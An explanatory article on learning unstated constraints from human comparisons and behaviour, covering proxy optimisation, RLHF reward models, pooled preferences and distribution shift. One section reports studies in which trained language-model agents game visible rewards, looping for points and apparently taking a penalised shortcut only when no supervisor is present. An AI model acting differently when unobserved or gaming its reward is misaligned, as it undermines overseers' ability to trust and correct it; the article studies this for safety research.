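# Learning unstated constraints from preferences and behaviour: methods, and how they fail under distribution shift

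## Unstated constraints and why an optimiser breaks them

An unstated constraint, which some papers call an "implicit constraint", is a limit on behaviour that people expect an AI system to respect, although nobody put it into the system's reward or instructions. In a standard example from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), someone who asks a robot to move a box across a room also wants it not to break a vase on the way, scratch the furniture or bump into people. Researchers have tried to learn such limits from other evidence, such as the choices people make between two samples of behaviour, how they do a task themselves, the state they keep their surroundings in, and the incomplete instruction itself. A limit learned this way can fail later, either because the system meets a situation that the evidence did not cover or because training has steered it into behaviour that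 nobody had judged.

Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot on a housing estate only for speed, so it loses one point for each minute of travel. The shortest route saves 3 minutes but crosses a flower bed, and the residents dislike the damage as much as a 5-minute delay. The shortcut is worth +3 under the specified reward, which is the reward function the designer wrote. It is worth 3 − 5 = −2 under the residents' true utility, which covers everything they want, including the limits nobody wrote down. As the robot gets better at its task, it finds the shortcut and takes it on every delivery, so it serves the residents worse than a less capable robot that never found it.

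### What counts as an unstated constraint

A preference can be traded against other goals, whereas a constraint rules an option out. The residents may prefer quiet deliveries and still put up with some noise to get their parcels sooner. But if they expect the robot to keep off the flowers, they do not expect it to work out each morning whether a shortcut saves enough time to justify crossing them. The 5-minute figure blurs this distinction because it looks like the time saving that would justify a crossing. If it is, a shortcut that saves 6 minutes is fine. If it only measures how much people mind when the robot breaks a limit, the 6-minute shortcut is as unwelcome as the 3-minute one. Observing the 3-minute case cannot show which reading is right, because the crossing is unacceptable under both.

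A side effect is any change that the system makes beyond its task, and people welcome some side effects. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a small simulated room with a toy train that runs on batteries. A robot on its way to a door should use up a battery on the train, because the owner wants the train to keep running. In another of the paper's rooms, a vase stands in the robot's path, and nobody wants it broken. A penalty on every change would discourage both using the battery and breaking the vase. An explicit rule can have exactly the same content as an unstated constraint. Once the designer types "keep off the flower bed" into the robot's instructions, the constraint is no longer unstated, but the residents care about it just as much as before.

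Suppose that someone lies injured on the far side of the bed and the robot is carrying a first-aid kit. Nearly everyone would want it to drive straight across. The limit still fits the definition of a constraint, because the residents expected something closer to "don't cross the bed to save time on a delivery" than "never cross the bed". That limit doesn't apply to helping the injured person, but it does apply to delivering a parcel that is already twenty minutes late. Unstated constraints therefore have unstated exceptions, and a system that learns the limit without the exceptions has learned the wrong limit. Someone who thinks that all values trade off can still describe the limit as a very large penalty for crossing. But if enough neighbours each gained a minute, their combined benefit would eventually outweigh the penalty, whereas a limit would still rule out the crossing.

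### Why people leave constraints out

Shah and colleagues suggest that designers easily forget some constraints because our surroundings already satisfy them. The flower bed is intact because everybody on the estate walks round it, so the designer is unlikely to think of it when writing a reward. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in early AI research. A formal description of an action has to specify everything that stays the same as well as what changes, and the list of things that stay the same has no obvious end. Shah and colleagues apply this idea to rewards, which tend to include the task but omit the "frame properties", the things the system should leave as they are.

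Other constraints go unmentioned because the designer assumes they are obvious. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) give the example of a driver rewarded for short travel time. That is a sensible instruction to give a person, because a human driver already knows the "unwritten and unspoken constraints" about traffic rules and passers-by, just as a human courier would need no warning about the flowers.

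A designer may also remember a constraint and want to include it, but be unable to put it into a formula. Damage to a flower bed, for example, is hard to define as a function of wheel positions and camera images. The definition has to settle whether a tyre on the edging stones counts, or a crossing in January when nothing grows. Leike and colleagues call the attempt to specify every such limit labour-intensive and brittle. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to one that people who draft contracts know well. A reward function, like a contract, has to turn an intended goal into terms that someone can implement, and it loses part of the goal on the way. A checklist would remind designers of constraints they had forgotten, but it would do little to help them define damage, which is why much of the work on this subject tries to learn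 the constraint from examples.

### The formal vocabulary

Researchers usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a number of steps $T$. It also has a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, which can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the delivery robot, a state would include its position, its parcel and the condition of the flower bed.

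A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rule is usually a neural network. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$; for a language model, it is a prompt with its response, or a run of tool calls. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total reward:

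$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The condition of the flower bed can be part of the state and still not affect $J$ if $r$ has no term for it.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\alpha \geq 0$. The problem is then to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \leq \alpha.$$

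Anwar and colleagues call a constraint hard when $\alpha = 0$ and soft when $\alpha > 0$. Suppose each crossing of the flower bed has a cost of 1, and ignore the discount. With a budget of 0, the robot never crosses, however many minutes it would save. With a budget of 0.1, it may cross on one delivery in ten, because the budget applies to the average. A robot that maximises speed will use the whole budget, and few residents would find that acceptable. The formalism can also express the exception for the injured person, since $c$ depends on the state and can be zero when someone needs help, provided that the state records the emergency and someone anticipated it.

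Designers can use a learned function when they cannot write down what people want. A reward model $\hat r_\theta(\tau)$ is a function with parameters $\theta$, fitted to human judgements, that scores behaviour $\tau$. Developers use these scores to train or select behaviour. Fitting usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose the better of two options more reliably the further apart the options are in utility. A cost model is a similar learned function that scores only how far behaviour violates a constraint.

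Such functions are at their most trustworthy on cases like those that went into fitting them. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones that come up in use, $P_{\text{fit}}(\tau) \neq P_{\text{use}}(\tau)$. Writing out the probability of a trajectory makes it plain where the difference can come from:

$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

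A change in the starting state $P(s_1)$ or in the transitions $p$ puts the system in a new situation. Leike and colleagues give a minimal example in which a bridge over a lake of lava sits one cell higher or lower in the test than in training. A change in $\pi$ leaves the world the same but takes the system to places it did not go before. If early versions of the delivery robot kept to the paths, the residents' judgements of those trips don't cover flower beds, and a later version that has learned to take shortcuts off the paths spends much of its day in places where no judgement applies. Training against a learned score causes this kind of shift by itself, and researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true utility falls.

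### Why better optimisation makes the omission worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that under fairly general conditions an optimiser will deplete whatever its objective leaves out. In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$, and people's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every one of them. The attributes draw on common resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. The model expresses this as a condition $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only $J < L$ attributes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

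Suppose the process settles in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute the proxy rewards, which would raise the proxy. The state was therefore not the best available by the proxy, so the process can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. On the housing estate, the shared resource is ground. Flowers take up some of it, and the robot can use the same ground to go faster.

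Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. People care about four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being), and true utility is their sum. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the attributes' squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where true utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As it moves resources towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility is 20, the highest value the constraint allows. Anyone who checked the system at that point would conclude that it was working. But the proxy is only 10 there, so optimisation continues until the system ends near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the proxy has risen to 14.1 and true utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

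Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true utility below any chosen level. If the compactness condition fails, some proxy and some path of optimisation avoid this. In the recommendation example, the damage stops at 14.1 because, with a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The damage to the flower bed is also limited, since it cannot get worse than bare earth.

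How far this argument applies to real systems depends on its assumptions, several of which can be disputed. The easiest to dispute is that every attribute competes with every other. An optimiser gains from lowering an omitted attribute only if doing so frees something useful for the task, and most of what the residents value has no bearing on delivery times. Denting letterboxes, for example, would not help the robot deliver faster. The argument therefore applies fully only to omitted attributes that interfere with the task, which are also the ones a designer would most want to know about.

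Another objection is that the robot may not optimise completely. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that, when the rewarded variables need only reach plausible values, it is not obvious that a system optimising them will push the others to extreme values, as is often claimed. A robot that must deliver within half an hour, with no extra reward for taking twenty minutes, may have no reason to cross the flower bed. The assumption that utility rises strictly with every attribute is also doubtful, because people stop caring about having more of many things, and a small loss then does not make them worse off.

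Experiments suggest that the outcome varies from one faulty proxy to another. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, and some measured it over too narrow an area. Not all nine led to a policy with low true reward.

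The assumption that matters most in practice is that the proxy stays fixed, because designers do notice flattened flowers and rewrite the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps updating the proxy, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most at that moment, can secure steady gains. The proof needs a robot that gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for rewarded ones, and that changes the world slowly compared with the designer's reactions. Without the first condition, the best guarantee is zero gain, which the designer gets by switching the robot off at once. Alternatively, if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. But the robot then needs some knowledge of what those attributes are, which the reward did not provide.

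### Language-model agents with a hidden safety score

Leike and colleagues built gridworlds that measure the gap between reward and intention. Each is a board of at most ten by ten cells, with a visible reward and a separate performance score that the agent never observes. The two differ in some environments, to imitate an incomplete specification, and coincide in others, where the difficulty is of another kind. Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward.

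Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the exercise with language models. They presented each board as text and told the model only which symbol it was and which four moves it could make, with no mention of a goal, a reward or a danger. They then trained four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts from the same starting point (four here) and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average.

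| Environment | Reward and hidden score | 1.5B and 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | differ | reward rises, hidden score stays near 0 | reward about 25, hidden about 10 in two of three runs; one run stalls | reward about 40, hidden about 25 (training unfinished) |
| Boat Race | differ | back-and-forth loop | reward about 22, hidden near 0 | same as 7B (training unfinished) |
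| Distributional Shift | coincide | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Island Navigation | coincide | heads for the water | heads for the water | one run reaches the goal reliably, at about 45 |

In Island Navigation, the models mistook water for the goal, and because each step subtracts a point, they scored higher by drowning early than by wandering. Unlike the other two failures, this one has nothing to do with unstated constraints. Before training, the models showed no comparable gap between reward and hidden score, but they also scored near the minimum, which left little room for a gap to appear.

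In Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of all episodes. The payoffs make it hard to accept Çağatan and Zhao's explanation that exploration fails because the model is competent enough to spot the short path at once and locks onto it before it can discover the safe one. According to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the unsupervised shortcut earns 47 in visible reward and 17 on the hidden score, while the safe path earns 41 on both. An agent that explored thoroughly would find the safe path but still take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. If the same payoffs hold in Çağatan and Zhao's version, an agent that always took the shortcut would average 32 in visible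 reward and 17 on the hidden score, and one that took it only when unsupervised would average 44 and 29. The 14B model averaged about 40 and 25, much closer to the second agent, which suggests that it had found the safe path and used it selectively.

Boat Race is a ring of eight cells, four of them arrow tiles. Entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction earns 3 points, every move loses 1, and the hidden score counts progress round the track. A full lap takes eight moves and earns 12 − 8 = 4. Stepping onto one arrow tile and back off again takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1. Both come to half a point per move, or 25 over the fifty moves of an episode, so the trained models were already close to the maximum with 22. Exploration could affect which of the two a model settles on, but the reward gives it no reason to switch to laps. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with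 Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent with fewer than 16,000 parameters, trained on the visible reward alone, also finds the loop, so finding it doesn't take a language model's competence. The arrows are a means to completing laps, but the agent is rewarded for entering them as if that were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step like this keeps the best-scoring policy at that step.

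Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, mainly on Absent Supervisor: credit for individual steps, prompts that urged exploration, a memory of ten moves instead of two, and a bonus for randomness. None of them led to the safe policy, as one would expect if the model lacked information about what people want. In a separate test without training, it helped to tell a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its task in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but the reasoning version of the same model reached 48 with no instruction. A good hidden score does not prove that a model has learned a limit, however. In an environment that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, the same reasoning model scored 41 because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

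Gallego supplied the missing information directly. He had language models play five of the gridworlds and rewrite their own instructions after each round, with their weights unchanged. In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. Given only the visible reward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with a median of 45 points and a hidden score of 35. When it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step, it scored 43 on both. In Boat Race, reflection on the reward alone lowered both the visible and hidden scores, so "reward hacking" is a poor description of that result. The warnings came from the hidden score itself, so these experiments relied on someone having already written the constraint down.

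## Learning constraints from comparisons between behaviours

A resident who could not define damage to a flower bed can still watch two videos of the robot and say which trip was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that such choices can replace a written reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. In the robot tasks, 700 choices trained agents nearly as well as the true reward did. About 900 choices taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which a reward is hard to write. Most later work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including the training of chatbots, uses the same method. Comparisons can also convey constraints that nobody wrote down, because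 people mark a clip down for anything they dislike in it, even if it is unrelated to the task.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

The policy acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, all in parallel. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, which changes the behaviour people see in later clips.

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn scores into predictions. The reward model scores every step, and the score of a clip $\tau$ is the sum over its steps:

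$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau^1)}}{e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau^1)} + e^{\hat r_\theta(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\hat r_\theta(\tau^1) - \hat r_\theta(\tau^2)\right)}}, \qquad \hat r_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. On the housing estate, the safe path scores 2 more than the shortcut, so a resident picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. With a gap of 0, residents are equally likely to pick either trip, and with a gap of 5 they pick the better one more than 99 times in 100. The size of the fitted gap also depends on how consistently people choose. If the residents were less attentive, the same dislike of the damage would produce a smaller gap.

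The parameters $\theta$ come from minimising the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_i \left[\mu_i \log P_i + (1-\mu_i)\log(1-P_i)\right],$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of pair $i$, and $\mu_i$ is 1 if they did, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ if they called it a tie. Suppose 100 residents compare the safe path with the shortcut and 88 choose the safe path. A model that gives both trips the same score has a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A gap of 2 brings the loss down to 0.37. A gap of 4 raises it again to 0.50, because the model is then too confident and pays heavily for the twelve people who chose the shortcut. Training therefore settles where the predicted share matches the observed one.

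People judge a clip as a whole, so one comparison is rarely enough to identify which part of it they objected to. Let a trip's score be $-w_m m - w_d d$, where $m$ is the number of minutes, $d$ is the number of times the robot crosses the bed, and $w_m$ and $w_d$ are the weights to learn. The safe path takes 3 minutes longer and avoids one crossing, so the 88% result implies only that $w_d - 3w_m = 2$. Weights of 1 per minute and 5 per crossing satisfy this, but so do 2 and 8, or 0 and 2. A second comparison, between two routes that avoid the bed and differ by one minute, determines $w_m$. If 73% of residents choose the quicker route, $w_m$ is 1, so $w_d$ must be 5.

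Limits that everybody agrees on cause a different problem. If all 100 residents choose the safe path, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. The size of the learned penalty then depends on technical choices, such as when training stops, rather than on how much the residents mind. Mistakes also have a larger effect. If the fitted gap is 10 and one resident presses the wrong button, that slip adds 10 to the loss and pulls the penalty down. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from any one slip at about 3.

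### What the pairs have to contain

Suppose that the robot kept to the paths while the residents were judging it, so that every pair shows two trips that left the bed alone. The pairs differ in minutes by $\Delta m_i$ and in crossings by 0, and the predicted probabilities are

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_m \Delta m_i \,+\, w_d \cdot 0)}}.$$

The damage weight has dropped out, so the likelihood of the residents' choices is the same whether $w_d$ is 5, 0 or −5, and a million more comparisons of this kind would not change that. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the general rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. With a linear reward, fitting is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, and it can identify only those changes in the weights that alter the difference in reward between the options in some pair. Clips of trampled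 flowers would not help if both trips in every pair crossed the bed once. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly add to the loss, would then push $w_d$ to 0, and the shortcut would beat the safe path by 3. A neural network has no separate damage weight, so it would still give crossings a score, but that score would not be based on anyone's opinion of crossings.

Careful training behaviour thus makes the limit harder to learn. Developers can try to choose more informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. But they could only use clips of what the policy had already done, and in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed helped more. When they collected labels only at the start of training,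 an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

The person judging must also be able to see the difference. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques in the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because people watching a video cannot see torque. If the estate's manager wanted the delivery robot to spare its motors, the residents' choices would not convey that. In another task, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and these labels trained the robot better than labels computed from the true reward. Some of what a reward model appears to learn from people's tastes may therefore come from instructions that stated the constraint to the people judging.

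### What a choice reveals when the clip stops early

Adding up the rewards within a clip assumes that people judge only what happens in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that it is the wrong quantity. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car that was about to hit the wall but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before anything bad happens, but most people would prefer the driving in the second.

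Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most that anyone could still achieve from state $s$. People then choose according to the same logistic curve as before, with negative regret in place of partial return.

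Suppose the delivery robot on the estate is at a fork where the safe path takes 7 minutes and the shortcut through the flower bed takes 4. It loses one point per minute and 5 points for damaging the flowers, so its best possible total is −7. One clip shows the robot driving along the safe path for a minute, and the other shows it driving for a minute up to the edge of the bed. From there, it will lose another 8 points whether it crosses the bed (3 minutes plus the damage) or goes back and takes the safe path (8 minutes).

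| One-minute clip | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the safe path | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| Up to the edge of the bed | −1 | −8 | 2 |

If people judge by partial return, they split evenly between the clips, and their choices reveal nothing about the flowers. If they judge by regret, 88% prefer the safe path, although neither clip shows any damage. If a developer fits these regret-based choices as if they were based on partial return, the resulting reward model penalises driving towards the bed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up paper, examines this mistake. The fitted scores measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. They still steer the robot correctly on the current estate, but they depend on its layout. If a new front door opened beside the bed, the penalty for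 driving towards the bed would remain for no good reason.

The two accounts agree when both clips start from the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. People who judge a chatbot usually compare complete answers, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models follows from either account. The paper also says partial return is still the most common choice, largely because it is simpler to fit.

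Partial return has two further weaknesses for learning limits. The first is that adding the same constant to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. Knox and colleagues point out that this can reverse which behaviour is best in a task that ends on success. An agent that loses a point per step hurries to the goal, and one that gains a point per step stays away from it for ever, yet both rewards predict the same choices. The second weakness concerns risk. Suppose the robot can race along the edge of the bed, with an even chance of getting past or of flattening the flowers, which carries a penalty of 10. People who always choose the better outcome will rank the lucky run first, the cautious trip second and the unlucky run last, whether getting past is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only at 11, so the ranking does not show how much risk to the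 flowers they would accept. Occasional inconsistency in people's choices helps, because its frequency indicates how far apart the outcomes are in value.

To see which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues asked online workers to compare clips from a grid world where a delivery vehicle loses points for each road cell, and fails and loses 50 points if it hits a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies. The regret account assumes that people can recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is reasonable for routes past a sheep but less so for specialised work that the people judging could not do themselves.

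### Pooling people with different aims

So far the residents have all wanted the same thing, but real data sets combine the choices of many people, and the reward model usually has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not given to the model. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its observed win rate. Predicted win rates rise with the fitted scores, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed win rates.

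In an example with three routes, 60% of residents rank them shortcut, safe path, long detour, and the other 40% rank them safe path, long detour, shortcut. Each cell below gives the share of residents who prefer the route in that row to the route in that column, with 50% entered where a route is compared with itself.

| Route | Against shortcut | Against safe path | Against detour | Borda count |
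|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Safe path | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Long detour | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The fitted model ranks the safe path first, although most residents prefer the shortcut to it. The model predicts that 58% would choose the safe path over the shortcut, when only 40% did, because a single score per route cannot reproduce all three results. If the detour is left out of the comparisons, the shortcut wins by 60 to 40, so the robot learns to spare the flowers only if the comparisons include the detour, a route that nobody wants.

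Residents who favour the shortcut could exploit this by claiming to prefer the detour to the safe path. If a little over a fifth of all residents did so, the safe path's Borda count would fall below the shortcut's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way whenever their choices are used to train a shared model.

The ranking also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose the shortcut raises utility by 3 for each of the 60% and lowers it by 20 for each of the others, perhaps because they planted the flowers. Average utility then falls by 6.2, but with only two routes to compare, the fitted model still ranks the shortcut higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poorer students. They also prove that no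 method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, since a vote against the shortcut looks the same whether the voter would lose 1 or 20. The ranking does match average utility when individual utilities are spread around their average in the same way for every option. This condition fails when a limit matters greatly to some people and not at all to others, because their utilities vary much more for routes that cross it.

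Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on real labels from a public data set of chatbot conversations. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy at judging helpfulness (68.2% against 72.6%), but it lost much of the constraint against harmful answers that the harmlessness model had learned.

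Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. An answer with both favourable and unfavourable labels gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can judge it by the bottom of that range, which roughly gives the strictest judge a veto. In the better of two versions, this cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. In the other, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3% and accuracy dropped by two points. The model trained on harmlessness alone preferred harmful answers much less often than either version, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

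### A shared limit within a mixed crowd

People with different aims may still agree about what is off limits. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, try to extract that agreement from pooled comparisons and reuse it in new tasks. They split the reward behind each person's choices into two parts,

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

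where $z$ stands for the person's unknown aims. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. A new task comes with a reward $r_{\text{new}}$ that contains no safety term, and the system has to complete the task while respecting the shared limit.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which the limit survives pooling. If clips have $L$ steps and

$$K > 2L \max_{s,a,z} |r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)|,$$

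then a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one. The personal rewards of two clips can differ by at most the right-hand side, so a single violation outweighs anything a person could gain from it. Everyone therefore prefers the safe clip, and Borda count preserves a unanimous preference. For trips of ten steps with a personal reward between −1 and 1 per step, $K$ must exceed 20. A penalty of 5 falls well short, since a resident who gained enough from the shortcut would vote for it. The theorem thus covers limits that nobody would trade away, and leaves out dislikes, however common. It also concerns only the ranking. How far apart the scores lie becomes important once a designer adds them to another reward.

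The second theorem describes what else the model absorbs. Let $|\mathcal{T}|$ be the number of possible clips, and for any two clips on which people disagree, let $N$ be the number of clips that group $k$ ranks between them. If the group supplies more than

$$\frac{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}{\min N + |\mathcal{T}|}$$

of the data, the fitted ranking is that group's own ranking from top to bottom. In the example with three routes, the residents who favour the shortcut rank nothing between it and the safe path, so $\min N = 0$ and the threshold is two thirds. At 60% they fell short, and the safe path came first. At exactly two thirds the two routes would tie, and at 70% the shortcut would win. The threshold is never below one half, and it approaches 1 when there are many clips and people disagree about close neighbours in the group's ranking, so the theorem often guarantees nothing. A large group can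 still tilt the scores without dictating the whole order.

The obvious way to reuse the limit is to add the learned reward to the new one, as $(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat r$, where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. This also carries over any other preferences in the learned reward. Suppose most of the residents who compared trips wanted a slow, quiet robot. The learned reward would then penalise driving fast as well as crossing the flowers, even on an urgent errand. With a small $\omega$ the robot might cross the flowers, and with a large one it would arrive late.

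### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown therefore keep the learned reward out of the new task and restrict how the agent can behave. Their method takes the comparisons in sets of 16, with each set coming from one unidentified person. An encoder network compresses each set into four numbers that represent the person's aims, and a reward model that also receives those numbers learns to predict that person's choices. A low-level policy then learns, for any setting of the four numbers, to behave as a person with those aims would like. Lin and Brown call these behaviours skills. On a new task, the skills stay fixed, and a high-level policy learns which one to use at each step. It is trained only on the new task's reward and a penalty for selecting skills unlike those in the data.

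The method has two versions. Safe-VPL (variational preference learning) fits the rewards first, then trains the skills on recorded behaviour. Safe-CPL (contrastive preference learning) learns the skills directly from the comparisons, assuming that people choose by regret.

The argument for safety is that if no skill ever performs an unsafe action, no sequence of skills can contain one. This requires each skill to act safely from wherever another skill leaves the robot, including places it would never have gone by itself. The argument also doesn't extend to limits on total cost. Lin and Brown give the example of two skills that each incur a cost of 1, one at the first step and the other at the second. Each stays within a budget of 1, but switching from the first skill to the second after the first step gives a total cost of 2. An agent built this way can also do only what its skills can produce,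 so it may fail at a task that needs behaviour nobody in the crowd wanted.

### Tests with simulated raters

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated environments. In three of them, a ball has to reach targets or keep to a set speed without entering hazardous areas. In the other three, a walking or swimming robot has to move in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. A program, rather than people, computed every preference label from reward functions that Lin and Brown had written with the shared limit built in.

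The table gives averages over the six environments. A task reward of 1 equals the reward of an agent that knew the true limit, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the true limit | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Reward combination ($\omega = 0.5$) | 0.82 | 0.05 |
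| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

All the methods that used comparisons removed at least 95% of the violations, including plain reward combination, whose main drawback at this weight was lost task performance. The agent trained on comparisons about safety alone used much the same procedure and lost no task performance. This suggests that the loss came from mixing personal aims into the labels, and it supports fitting a separate cost model where developers can ask about safety separately. These figures are averages, and results varied a good deal between environments. Reward combination did better than both new versions in two environments, with no violations and a higher task reward. Almost all of Safe-VPL's cost came from the one environment in which hazards appear in new places each time, where its cost was higher than that of reward combination (0.17 against 0.10).

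The difference was larger when the weight was less well chosen. Reward combination had an average cost of 0.35 over ten values of $\omega$ from 0.1 to 1. Using the average seems fair, because a designer could find the best weight only by measuring violations of a limit that nobody has written down.

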